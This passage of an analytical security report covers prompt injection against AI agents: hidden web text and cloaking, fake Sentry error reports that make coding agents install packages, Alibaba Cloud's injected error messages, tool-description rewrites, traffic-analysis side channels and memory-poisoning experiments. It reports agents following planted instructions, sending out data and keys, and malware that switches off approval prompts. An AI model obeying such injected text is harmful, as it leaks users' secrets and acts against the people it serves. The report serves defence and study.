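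All these searches start from known phrases, and the EchoLeak e-mail contained none. They therefore mainly find attackers who do not mind being obvious, a weakness that matters more for espionage than for petty fraud.

### Pages that look different to an agent

About 70 per cent of the injections in the academic study were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as comments in the code, metadata or the headers a server sends with the page. Other injections were in the page itself, but their text was transparent, shrunk to a single pixel or moved off the screen. In all these cases the person and the agent receive the same file, and a careful reader of the source code can find the instruction.

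If a web server can recognise an agent by how the agent identifies itself or behaves, it can also send the agent text that no human visitor receives. Khodayari and colleagues describe this technique, called cloaking, as a recent idea that few sites have adopted, and discuss it mainly as a way for publishers to keep agents out. Google found a cruder, related technique, in which a hidden instruction directs AI readers to another page that sends endless text. Cloaking would be harder to detect than hidden text, because an investigator who opens the same address later may see only the harmless version.

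Instructions to agents can be benign. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a visible note asking AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. The report describes what Unit 42 believed to be the first real attempt to get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer. The page sold "military glasses" and contained hidden text stating that the advertisement had already passed review. Unit 42 knew of no case of such an attempt fooling a review system in actual use.

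### From hidden text to payments

Zscaler, another security company, tested two live fraud campaigns on models. The first used a website that posed as documentation for a Python package and appeared high in search results. Its hidden text and metadata presented a $3 licence fee as the solution to a programming error. Zscaler gave an agent a web browser and a payment tool, told it to help developers with coding problems, and ran it with 26 models. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that four of the models paid the fee: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

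In Zscaler's test, the agent had no spending limit and no real money. Zscaler calls the result "measurable real-world impact", but it tested the models in a sandbox. According to SC Media, the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small amount the site requested, so there is no sign that any agent outside the test had paid. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the low price might be deliberate, because a few dollars would not trigger fraud alerts or exceed a typical agent's spending limit. The page also asked human visitors to pay.

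The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to declare the false site authoritative. Two of the 26 models accepted it, each in a different set-up. When Zscaler also supplied the genuine site, the false site fooled none of the models. Independent information evidently helps, but there may be few genuine sources to contradict an attacker who writes about an obscure supplier or an internal project.

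Criminals have also started to combine hidden instructions with ordinary phishing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports on an email that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden text that could make an AI assistant present the message as urgent or legitimate. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on the sender's reputation. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article names no state.

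### False error reports through Sentry

Many companies use Sentry, a monitoring service that collects error reports from their websites and apps. To send these reports from a visitor's browser, a web page must contain a key that identifies the company's project. The key is public by design and lets anyone submit a report. In June 2026 the company Tenet Security showed that an attacker could use a false report to take over a coding agent.

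The researchers submitted an error with a made-up "resolution" section, formatted like Sentry's own advice. When a developer later asked an agent to deal with open errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and, in many cases, ran the command in it, which installed a harmless test package from npm. A malicious package would have had the developer's permissions and could have read cloud keys, access tokens and the addresses of private code repositories.

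Tenet named the technique "agentjacking" and reported an 85 per cent success rate in controlled tests with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Some agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Outside Tenet's laboratory, agents at more than 100 organisations executed the test package, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports more than 100 agents, rather than organisations, with confirmed execution at organisations ranging from the Fortune 500 to independent developers.

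The demonstration is stronger evidence than a sandbox test because it worked on agents that companies had set up for their own use. The larger number in Tenet's report, 2,388 exposed organisations, is weaker evidence. It counts organisations whose Sentry key Tenet could find, and a key is dangerous only if an agent with enough access reads the Sentry reports. Tenet also has a product to promote and concludes that only protection at the agent itself can stop the attack. In August it announced that half of the Fortune 500 were vulnerable to a technique that uses a company's own agents to reroute its e-mail and web traffic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. That figure needs independent confirmation.

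Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined a fundamental fix, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for the text that Tenet had used. The refusal is understandable, because an error report has to contain whatever the failing program produced, and part of that often comes from the user who triggered the error. The same is true of support tickets, bug reports and server logs. An agent that investigates suspicious e-mails has to read them. Security and maintenance agents therefore can't avoid reading text written by attackers, so defenders can act only on the other two of the three conditions.

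| Condition | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak | Sentry demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Mail, files and chats that Copilot retrieves | The user's Gmail inbox | Keys and tokens on the developer's machine |
| Untrusted content | An e-mail from outside | An e-mail with invisible text | A false error report |
| Way out | An image that the browser loads | A web address that the agent visits | A package that the agent downloads and runs |

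Tenet could have done little with a maintenance agent that was allowed to read error reports and propose a repair, but not to install packages or reach the company's keys. Many developers instead give their agents full access and permission to act without asking. According to an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, summarised by the Japanese news site @IT, monitoring software rarely notices when such an agent is misused, because running scripts, reading configuration files that contain passwords and installing packages are all normal activities on a developer's computer.

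Kaspersky's review also includes a real theft, which began in August 2025 with malicious versions of Nx, a package for building software. The malware checked whether the victim had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q installed, then started the agent with its approval prompts switched off and told it to find wallets and keys. The attackers obtained thousands of secrets from hundreds of organisations, although some models refused. In this case, the attackers were already running code on the machine and used the agent to search it. So far, few confirmed break-ins have begun with hidden text alone.

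### What a state would do differently

The attackers who plant the web injections wait for any agent that happens to read the page. An intelligence service would more likely choose one ministry or contractor first, then target the agent it uses.

The service may need little effort to find out which agent that is. The code of a public website or mobile app shows whether an organisation uses Sentry, and job advertisements or procurement notices may name its office software. The service could then buy the same product and rehearse the attack. Ravia mentions studying what a target is likely to ask Copilot, so that Copilot retrieves the planted e-mail in response to the right question. An outsider has to guess, which is why the researchers covered so many topics in one message. A service that has read the ministry's correspondence could write one short e-mail about a negotiation it knows an official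 will ask about next week.

A state could also send its instructions from an account the target already corresponds with. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* reports that a group Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components in 2026. The group used AI agents as its own tools and planted nothing for the victims' assistants. But anyone who controlled such an account could reply in an existing conversation with a customer, and the customer's assistant would probably treat the message as relevant. Rules that exclude mail from unknown senders would not block it. A state could also place its text in a tender document or on a web page that shows the instruction only to visitors from the ministry's network, and a company that runs an online service could write instructions into the service's responses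 without forging anything.

Content of this kind would never appear in Common Crawl, and it would not need the stock phrases that scanners look for. If the data left from the provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak, the ministry's own logs might contain no record of it. The provider would have the best chance of noticing, if it kept the relevant records and knew what to search for.

A capable private team could carry out each step. Aim Security was a private company, although Ravia had earlier directed research in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, so the necessary skills are clearly available to states. A state mostly adds knowledge of the target and access to trusted accounts.

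A state might also decide that an attack like EchoLeak is not worth the effort. A stolen password opens the whole mailbox, while EchoLeak would have exposed only the data in Copilot's context. Microsoft could also fix the flaw for every customer at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. Such an attack is most attractive where a password alone is not enough to get in, or where a new login would raise an alarm but a question to the office assistant would not.

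No attack through hidden instructions appears to have been publicly attributed to a state by early December 2026, months after the Sentry demonstration. The state operations in the news are different. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*, which covers a survey by the security company TrendAI of Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean activity, describes hackers who use AI to rewrite malware, get through job interviews and research electricity infrastructure. The Barracuda e-mail came from a public-sector domain, but criminals also take over government mailboxes. EchoLeak and the Sentry demonstration show that hidden instructions worked against widely used products, and the web scans show that many people are trying simpler versions. State use is still an inference from those two facts and from what intelligence services are known to want.

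## Alibaba Cloud's error messages and a state's reach over services and networks

A company whose service an agent calls can put instructions directly in its response, while someone who plants them in an e-mail or on a web page has to hope that the agent reads them. In early December 2026, a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX reported that Alibaba Cloud had done this. His AI agent was querying his account through the company's official command-line tool, a program for managing rented servers and databases with typed commands. After about an hour of normal use, calls to the computing, database, billing and identity services began to fail, and some returned a 7,153-byte block of English text with instructions for the agent.

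The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text contained instructions for the agent to send back the computer's login name, the developer's e-mail address, the public IP address, the agent's name and model, and the address of the code repository. The instructions also covered the agent's task, its standing instructions, its limits and the tools it was allowed to use. Alibaba Cloud did not need any of this information to answer a billing question. The same information would help an intelligence service rehearse an attack on a copy of the agent.

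The developer sent nothing and looked for the source of the text. Malware on his computer or someone intercepting the connection could have produced the same effect. He therefore repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, a digital document that ties an encryption key to a domain name. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and his Mac held no extra certificate that would have let an interceptor pose as the company. With a general-purpose web client, the text appeared only if the request carried the exact string the official tool uses to identify itself. When he changed the version number or processor type in that string, the text disappeared, according to ITHome's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*.

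On 2 December Alibaba Cloud acknowledged the text as its own. It said frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse rule, which blocked the requests and returned the prompt. The company wanted the details so it could recognise malicious automation, and said it would use them only for security. It promised to apply such countermeasures only where the evidence of malicious use was conclusive, and to stop sending them as prompts.

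This statement is much stronger evidence of where the text came from than one person's tests. The rest of the case is less certain. All the tests come from one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result. The company blamed a high rate of requests, yet the developer received the text after a single request with the right identifying string. The Hacker News suggests that his earlier heavy use may have left some trace. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any of the data, and there is no sign that any agent sent it or that a government was involved.

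Some agents do answer such questions. In October 2026, researchers were tracking agents that had made over 2,600 attempts to get information from Alibaba's map service. The researchers hid text on a website inviting agents to use a messaging service, then asked those that wrote in about their assignments, technical environment and instructions. One agent withheld details of its system on security grounds but still revealed that its task was to check map information, according to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*.

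Providers are also finding it easier to tell agents from people. From version 3.5.0, Alibaba Cloud's tool detects common agent environments and marks their requests as coming from an agent. *AI Mode*, the documentation for this feature, gives ordinary reasons for it, such as troubleshooting and output that agents can process more easily. The developer had version 3.3.4, so the feature does not explain his case, but it would make cloaking easy for Alibaba Cloud. It also adds the recommended next step to error messages, so an agent cannot simply treat every instruction in an error as hostile.

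### What a certificate proves

The developer's connection used TLS, the encryption protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". The client and server first agree on a version and a set of algorithms. The server then presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two sides establish a shared secret key and use it to encrypt everything that follows. If all this succeeds, the developer knows that the response came from whoever controls the domain and that nobody changed it on the way.

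The certificate does not cover what the domain's owner chooses to write. This matters less with ordinary software. A billing program looks for the fields it expects, such as an amount and a date, and would have rejected several pages of prose as an error. An agent reads the prose, and on a developer's computer it can also look up the login name and the repository address. The instructions arrived in an error message, as in the Sentry demonstration, but here the service's operator had written them.

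To send such a message from Alibaba Cloud's domain, a criminal would have to break into the company or bribe an employee, but a government with power over the company might be able to order it. Neither the developer's certificate check nor a rule that agents may contact only approved services would distinguish the ordered message from an ordinary one.

### Tools that change after approval

A provider can also influence an agent through the descriptions of the tools it offers. An MCP server describes each tool, and the model uses this description to decide when to call the tool and what data to pass to it. An organisation may review the description before approving the tool, but the provider can rewrite it later.

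@IT summarises a hypothetical scenario from Microsoft in which a finance agent uses an outside service to verify suppliers' bank details. Someone changes the description of the service's tool so that it also calls for data on unpaid invoices. The agent starts including that data in its requests, while the employee still sees a normal answer about the bank account. Monitoring software is unlikely to flag this, because the agent is querying an approved service through its usual interface with the employee's own permissions.

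Ordinary programs also receive updates from their suppliers, as the PromptMink packages showed. A malicious update to a program usually contains code that a scanner can examine, but a change to a service's description may add only one sentence in plain language, and the service's code can stay the same.

The organisation can defend against this fairly simply by storing the description it approved and having its software block the tool whenever the text changes, until someone reviews the new version. It can also restrict the fields that the agent may fill in, so that a request to verify a bank account can carry a name and an account number but no invoices. Comparing texts does not work for a tool's responses, because they differ from call to call. Alibaba Cloud's error message would therefore have passed this check, but limiting what the agent could send and to which address would still have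 helped.

### What a government can order a provider to do

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security bodies. Chinese officials respond to foreign criticism by saying that the intelligence law also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, and that the government does not ask companies to install backdoors.

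The United States also has far-reaching powers. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider within US jurisdiction must comply with a valid order for data it controls, even if the data are stored abroad. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has allowed the government to make communications companies help it collect the messages of foreigners outside the country without a separate warrant for each person. Companies generally may not tell the people concerned. Congress has to renew Section 702 periodically.

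The US and China differ mainly in the limits on these powers. A US provider can challenge an order in court, and a special court reviews the rules for surveillance under Section 702. Chinese companies have no comparable independent court to turn to. But the American safeguards mainly protect people in the United States, so they offer much less to a foreign ministry that uses an American agent.

These laws are clearest about data that a provider already holds. For an agent, this may include the prompts, the documents it has read, the results from its tools and its stored memory. They are much less clear about whether a government could force a company to write instructions into its responses. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court settled the question. The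 broad wording of the Chinese law may leave more room for such an order. No government appears to have been publicly caught using either country's laws to turn a provider's service against a customer's agent.

Companies can nevertheless use their position covertly without any known government order. In June 2026 a developer took apart Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a hidden check present since 2 April. If the user connected through a proxy, the program checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the proxy's address matched a list of Chinese domains and AI laboratories. It recorded the result by changing the punctuation of the date in the text it sent to Anthropic. HK01's *中國工信部稱AI編程工具Claude模型存在安全後門隱患 危害嚴重* reports that the head of Claude Code called the check an experiment to prevent unauthorised resale and distillation (training a rival model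 on Claude's answers) and promised to remove it.

China's industry ministry called the check a backdoor and on 8 July told users to remove or update the affected versions. The published accounts describe a hidden marker on requests, which breaches trust but does not give anyone control of the computer. Alibaba had already decided to ban Claude Code in its offices from 10 July, and security was not the only possible motive. It recommended its own coding agent, Qoder, instead, and *列入“黑名单”，阿里为什么全面禁用Claude Code ？* (陈, 2026) quotes an Alibaba Cloud executive who calls coding the company's most important direction. Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities through almost 25,000 fake accounts.

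The developer could find Anthropic's check because it was part of a program on his own computer. A message from a server is harder to investigate afterwards. The provider can send it to a single customer for an hour and then stop, which may leave nothing to examine unless the customer has stored the full responses. Organisations that expect state adversaries should therefore keep complete records of what outside services send to their agents, not only a list of the services called.

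### When a government withdraws a model

A government can also harm an agent's users by cutting off the model. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Four days later, according to World Journal's *中國工信部：Claude有「後門」隱患 全面排查、立即卸載*, the US Commerce Department cited a threat to national security and ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and another advanced model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July.

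This is a documented case of a state interrupting the supply of models that agents depend on, though it was not an attack on anyone's agents. It affected allies as well as rivals. Export controls and sanctions have long interrupted access to ordinary software too, but programs already installed on a customer's own computers often keep working, while an agent whose model runs on a provider's servers stops at once.

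Switching to another model restores the service, but the new model may apply the standing instructions differently or request approval less often. An organisation that depends on agents for urgent work needs a second model that it has already tested with the same tools and permissions, preferably from a provider in a different jurisdiction or running on the organisation's own machines. Foreign-made models bring other risks, but an organisation can weigh these if it chooses the second model in advance, whereas in a crisis it might have to accept whatever model is still available.

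### How packet sizes reveal the topic of a conversation

A state with no power over the provider may still control part of the network between the provider and the user. TLS keeps an observer there from reading the messages but does not hide their timing or size.

Many services send each token of a model's answer as soon as it is ready, so that the user does not have to wait for the whole text. Encryption adds a roughly constant amount of data to each piece of text, so a longer token produces a larger packet. If an answer begins "Sure, there is a", an observer can infer pieces of 6, 6, 3 and 2 characters, counting the spaces and the comma. A model trained on such sequences can then guess the words. According to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky reconstructed 27 per cent of responses this way in 2024 and inferred the topic of 53 per cent.

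McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two researchers at Microsoft, showed in *Whisper Leak* that an observer can often recognise a topic without reconstructing any words. They chose one target topic, the legality of money laundering, and wrote 100 versions of a question about it. They put each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded only the size of each encrypted piece of the answer and the time since the previous one. They then trained classifiers to tell the money laundering questions from the others, and tested them on 20 versions they had held back.

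The researchers scored the classifiers on a scale where 100 per cent means finding every target conversation without a false alarm. The best classifier for each model scored above 97 per cent on 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lowest, between 71 and 84 per cent, on Google's and Amazon's models and one small Microsoft model. Packet sizes were usually more informative than timing.

To judge how useful this would be for surveillance, the researchers assumed 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find up to a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. They warn that this projection goes well beyond their test data, and their table shows how fragile it is. For four models, the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering falls from 100 to 10.5 per cent when the observer tries to find half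 of the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm would explain this drop if the test included a fifth of the unrelated conversations, or about 2,343. One error in 2,343 means about 4.27 false alarms for every target conversation, and 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) is 10.5 per cent. The perfect scores therefore probably mean that a classifier made no mistakes in a couple of thousand conversations, which is weak evidence of how it would perform on millions.

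False alarms are a serious obstacle to monitoring a whole country, but they matter less to a service watching one ministry that can wait for repeated matches. The researchers also found that their classifiers improved with more training data, which a state could easily collect by asking the commercial models its own questions.

### How an observer can recognise an agent

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots. A web search causes one burst of packets when the results arrive and another when the model summarises them. Image generation produces a short description, a pause and then a large transfer. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used such patterns to identify which of 50 specialised agents a person was using. They wrote prompts that made each agent use its characteristic functions, counted the packets and bytes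 in short intervals, and trained a neural network on these counts. It identified the right agent in 86.7 per cent of cases. It still performed well when users could also choose agents outside the set of 50.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. They guessed among 12 occupational groups, and for 49 real users the correct group was in the first three guesses 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. However, they worked from the users' stated preferences and did not monitor their traffic, and they assumed that each person used only one agent at a time.

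Encrypted traffic can also reveal the type of task. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) had teams of two to five agents work on ten types of task, including contract analysis, bug fixing and bargaining. An observer saw the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, but not the messages between agents. The figures below show how often a classifier correctly identified the type of task, averaged over the ten types.

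| What the observer uses | Agents contact each other directly | One agent coordinates the others |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic features | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Timing and order only, without sizes | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| Traffic of a single agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% |

These results come from a laboratory, where all the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server, every task belonged to one of the ten types, and the classifier knew where each task began and ended. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained the classifier on one form of teamwork and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent. A real organisation's agents would differ from the training examples in many more ways.

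An agent that runs on the user's own computer and searches the web is easier to track. The observer can usually see the names of the websites it visits, because the computer looks up each name before connecting and often repeats it unencrypted at the start of the connection. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) shows how the order and timing of these visits can reveal what the user asked for. If the shipyard's purchasing agent visited several valve manufacturers and then a freight company, an observer could guess its task without a neural network.

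An attacker can also make an agent's traffic reveal more. *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes an experimental skill that, once installed, changes how the agent communicates so that the pattern of its packets encodes private information. Anyone on the network path who knows the encoding can read it. The agent contacts only its usual model provider, so a list of approved addresses would not stop the leak. The method suits an adversary who can both place a skill and watch the network, which would be difficult for most criminals.

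A state's main advantage here is how much of the network it can observe. Somebody on the same Wi-Fi can carry out the basic attack, but only against people nearby. A government may have access to internet providers or undersea cables, can store traffic for years, and may know which addresses belong to a ministry. *Detecting Shadow AI* considers the same techniques as a way for companies to find unauthorised agents on their own networks. It lists the drawbacks that they require a place to capture traffic, a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and a willingness to accept uncertain answers. These requirements are less of an obstacle to an intelligence service than to a company.

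There is no public evidence of a state using these techniques against AI agents. Because they leave no trace on the victim's computers, any evidence would probably have to come from a leak or from the state itself. The techniques also reveal only limited information. For example, an observer could learn which contract-analysis agent a ministry uses, and therefore which product to practise attacks on, but not what the contract says.

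### Padding and other ways to hide the pattern

After the work by Weiss and colleagues, the internet company Cloudflare began adding random text to each streamed piece so that the piece's size no longer matched the token's. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported Whisper Leak to them in June 2025. Mistral and xAI also introduced fixes. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

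Padding reduced the classifier's score on one Microsoft-hosted model only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, although the researchers thought an attack was probably no longer practical with current techniques. Sending tokens in groups of five greatly reduced the risk for most models, but for one OpenAI model the score fell only from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent. Adding fake packets had a similar effect on this model and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

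Padding works less well for agents, because the steps of the work remain visible. The figures for timing and order show that an observer who couldn't see packet sizes at all would still be more than five times as accurate as guessing. But nobody needs to watch an agent's intermediate steps appear word by word, so its software could request each response as a whole. This would remove the token pattern but add some delay. An organisation could also send many agents' traffic through one shared connection, which would make it harder for an outside observer to separate the tasks. For the most sensitive work, it could run the model on its own network, so that an outsider would see only the agent's calls to other services.

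### What the cryptography findings change

None of these traffic studies broke encryption. On 5 December 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

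Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had urged the owners, operators and suppliers of US national security systems to speed up the same change, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. Lupa.cz's *Našli jsme slabiny v šifrování, které chrání internet* reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An agent's traffic would be worth storing because it can contain whole documents, the agent's instructions and sometimes passwords for its tools, and much of this may still be sensitive in ten years.

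The consequences for agents depend on which algorithms are weak. If an attacker could break the way the client and server establish their shared key, they could read past conversations they had recorded, and moving to new algorithms would protect only later ones. If they could forge the signatures on certificates, they could pose as Alibaba Cloud or another provider and send an agent false responses that pass the developer's certificate check. Forged signatures only help in a live attack, so replacing the algorithms in time would prevent this. Nobody has said publicly whether the new findings make either attack possible.

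The US government learned of the weaknesses before the public did, and the companies consulted it on what to disclose and when. If the weaknesses are exploitable, American intelligence has had a head start, although there is no public evidence that it has used them. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions, and the companies appear to be continuing the work.

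With post-quantum encryption, the size and timing of packets would still be visible, and a provider that sends instructions to its customers' agents would still have a valid certificate. A ministry that finishes switching to it in 2027 will therefore still need to pad its traffic and limit what its agents may send to an approved service.

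## Experiments on false entries in an agent's memory

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in what an agent stores for later sessions. Alibaba Cloud's text could affect an agent only while the text was in the context window. If the agent had saved part of it, that part could also have influenced later sessions unrelated to Alibaba Cloud.

Agents keep memory in three main ways. Coding agents load rule files such as CLAUDE.md, which the user or the agent can edit. Other agents have a model summarise each session and put the summaries into the context window in the next session. Many also have a searchable store, which turns each entry into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and retrieves the entries closest in meaning to the current request.

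*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies three stages that a false entry must pass. The agent must store the attacker's meaning, even if it changes the wording, then retrieve the entry during a later task and act differently because of it. An attack that passes each stage 80 per cent of the time succeeds in about half of all attempts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), so a high success rate for one stage can overstate how often the whole attack works. For example, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites a success rate of over 95 per cent for MINJA, an attack through ordinary conversation, but this covers only getting the entry stored.

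### From a web page to a later booking

Unit 42 carried a false entry through all three stages on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. Its researchers made a travel assistant that could book trips and read web pages, and switched on Bedrock's memory. In their scenario, an attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a web address. The page contained invisible instructions aimed at the model that summarises the session when it ends, so the assistant answered the user normally. The page imitated the format of the summariser's prompt. The summariser treated part of the page as instructions and copied them into the summary under an invented heading.

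Several days later the user returned to book another trip. Bedrock loaded the summary into the assistant's system instructions, which strongly influence what a model does. The assistant made the booking and used its web-reading tool to send the details to the attacker's server. The user had not opened a suspicious page in that session and saw nothing unusual.

Bedrock can keep such summaries for up to 365 days. The demonstration shows that the whole chain can work, but Unit 42 gives no success rate. It also left Guardrails, Bedrock's optional filter, off. Amazon replied that Guardrails provides effective protection when its policy against prompt attacks is on.

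### The *Bad Memory* experiment

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a malicious instruction is already in an agent's memory file. It compares this to stored cross-site scripting, an old web attack in which someone saves code on a site and it runs in later visitors' browsers. An ordinary sentence in an agent's memory can have the same effect.

The researchers created the working folder of a fictional software engineer, with a small programming project, personal finance notes and rules for the assistant. They tested two agent systems, Anthropic's Claude Code (with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5).

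The researchers planted each malicious rule in a file where it would look natural. A rule in the automatically loaded file required the agent to make every new program read and print the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. The rule's stated reason was a licence audit. A rule among the technical preferences called for an outdated package with known vulnerabilities. A rule in a general behaviour file required the agent to recommend an American Express card whenever the user asked about money.

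In the basic test, the user asked for something ordinary, such as a new search algorithm or advice on spending, and the researchers checked whether the agent followed the planted rule. A longer test added an unrelated session, in which the agent might reorganise its files, and then another ordinary task. Any changes to the files carried over to the next session. The researchers ran each combination ten times. The table shows how often the agent followed the rule in the basic test and how often the rule was still in memory after the longer test's three sessions.

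| Model | Key: followed | Key: still stored | Package: followed | Package: still stored | Card: followed | Card: still stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The stronger model in each system never added the code that exposes the key, but usually installed the outdated package, which looked like a normal project requirement. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but this does not show caution, because it still accepted the rule. In one case it copied the rule into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the folder, and left the installation to the user.

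With only ten trials, chance could strongly affect the results. An attack with a true success rate of 26 per cent would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. The first session of the longer test repeated the basic test, but Haiku added the key-reading code in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent in the basic test. The rates for different goals are also not comparable, because each rule was in a different file.

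The researchers planted the rules themselves. Their attempts to make the agents change trusted files by showing them outside content rarely worked. This need not contradict the Bedrock demonstration, because Bedrock summarises every session automatically, while a coding agent has to decide to edit its rules.

Attackers can also reach rule files through the public repositories from which many people copy them. Gadgil and colleagues cite an experiment in which Cisco researchers used a malicious npm package to alter Claude Code's memory across all projects. Anthropic has closed that route. Gadgil and colleagues add that malicious skills Snyk found on ClawHub changed agents' memory files so that the attack would persist.

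### Instructions that a model refuses but leaves in place

In every run of the longer test, Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key, but the key rule was still in the file at the end. It also recognised the credit card rule as a probable prompt injection, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. That rule remained in nine of ten runs. The two Codex models usually deleted the key rule and wrote a new one forbidding code that exposes the key.

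A rule that one model refuses may work on another. A user close to a usage limit may switch to a cheaper model such as Haiku, which followed the key rule in most runs. Gadgil and colleagues did not test switching between models, so this danger is a reasonable inference from separate results.

Removing the rule from the agent's memory may not be enough either, so anyone cleaning up after such an attack also has to check the agent's work. Haiku's compliance with the key rule rose from 60 per cent in the first programming task to 100 per cent in the second. The researchers attribute the rise to the code Haiku had already written, which made the rule look like established practice.

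An agent that automatically deletes rules it finds suspicious may delete genuine ones, and an attacker could try to provoke this. It would be safer for the surrounding software to disable a suspicious entry until the user decides whether to keep it.

When the researchers combined different attacks, an obvious one sometimes caused a subtle one to fail. Opus installed the outdated package in 70 to 80 per cent of runs when it encountered the rule about that package first, but never after a session in which it had refused to expose the key. A careful attacker would therefore plant only the subtle rule.

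### False experience instead of instructions

In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added three false records, none containing instructions, to a searchable store of 300 genuine ones. The false records were a technical fact, an incident report and a policy recommendation, and all three supported using a risky tool where a safer one was appropriate. For example, an agent that should first have diagnosed a fault might shut down the server instead. Both tools were legitimate, so a scan for malicious tools would have found nothing.

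Across ten models and three sets of tasks, the agents chose the risky tool in 50.5 to 85.9 per cent of cases. In one comparison, the attack's success rate fell from 78.6 to 59.4 per cent when all three false records were of the same type, presumably because records of different types seem to confirm one another. The rate fell by only 9.9 per cent on average when the attacker had to introduce the records through conversation. It dropped to 43.1 per cent when the memory store grew to 2,000 genuine records, so the records a busy agent accumulates in its normal work give some protection.

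These results assume that the attacker knows how the memory software rewrites entries, which is realistic for open-source software but less so for closed products. The tests also covered single decisions that nobody checked. An intelligence service that had read an organisation's real incident reports could imitate them well.

### What 2,614 simulated attacks can show

A study in the journal *IEEE Access* followed 2,614 simulated attacks over many steps and sorted them into four families: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. In an article republished by the technology site Stuff, a co-author compares the agent's memory to an employee's notebook in which someone secretly writes that requests from a certain person already have approval. The false entry has no effect until such a request arrives.

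Attacks that relied on slow drift or a hidden trigger could pass evaluations that examined one step at a time. In some sequences, the agent's behaviour became more worrying, then less so, before the attack developed. A good result halfway through is therefore weak evidence that an attack has failed.

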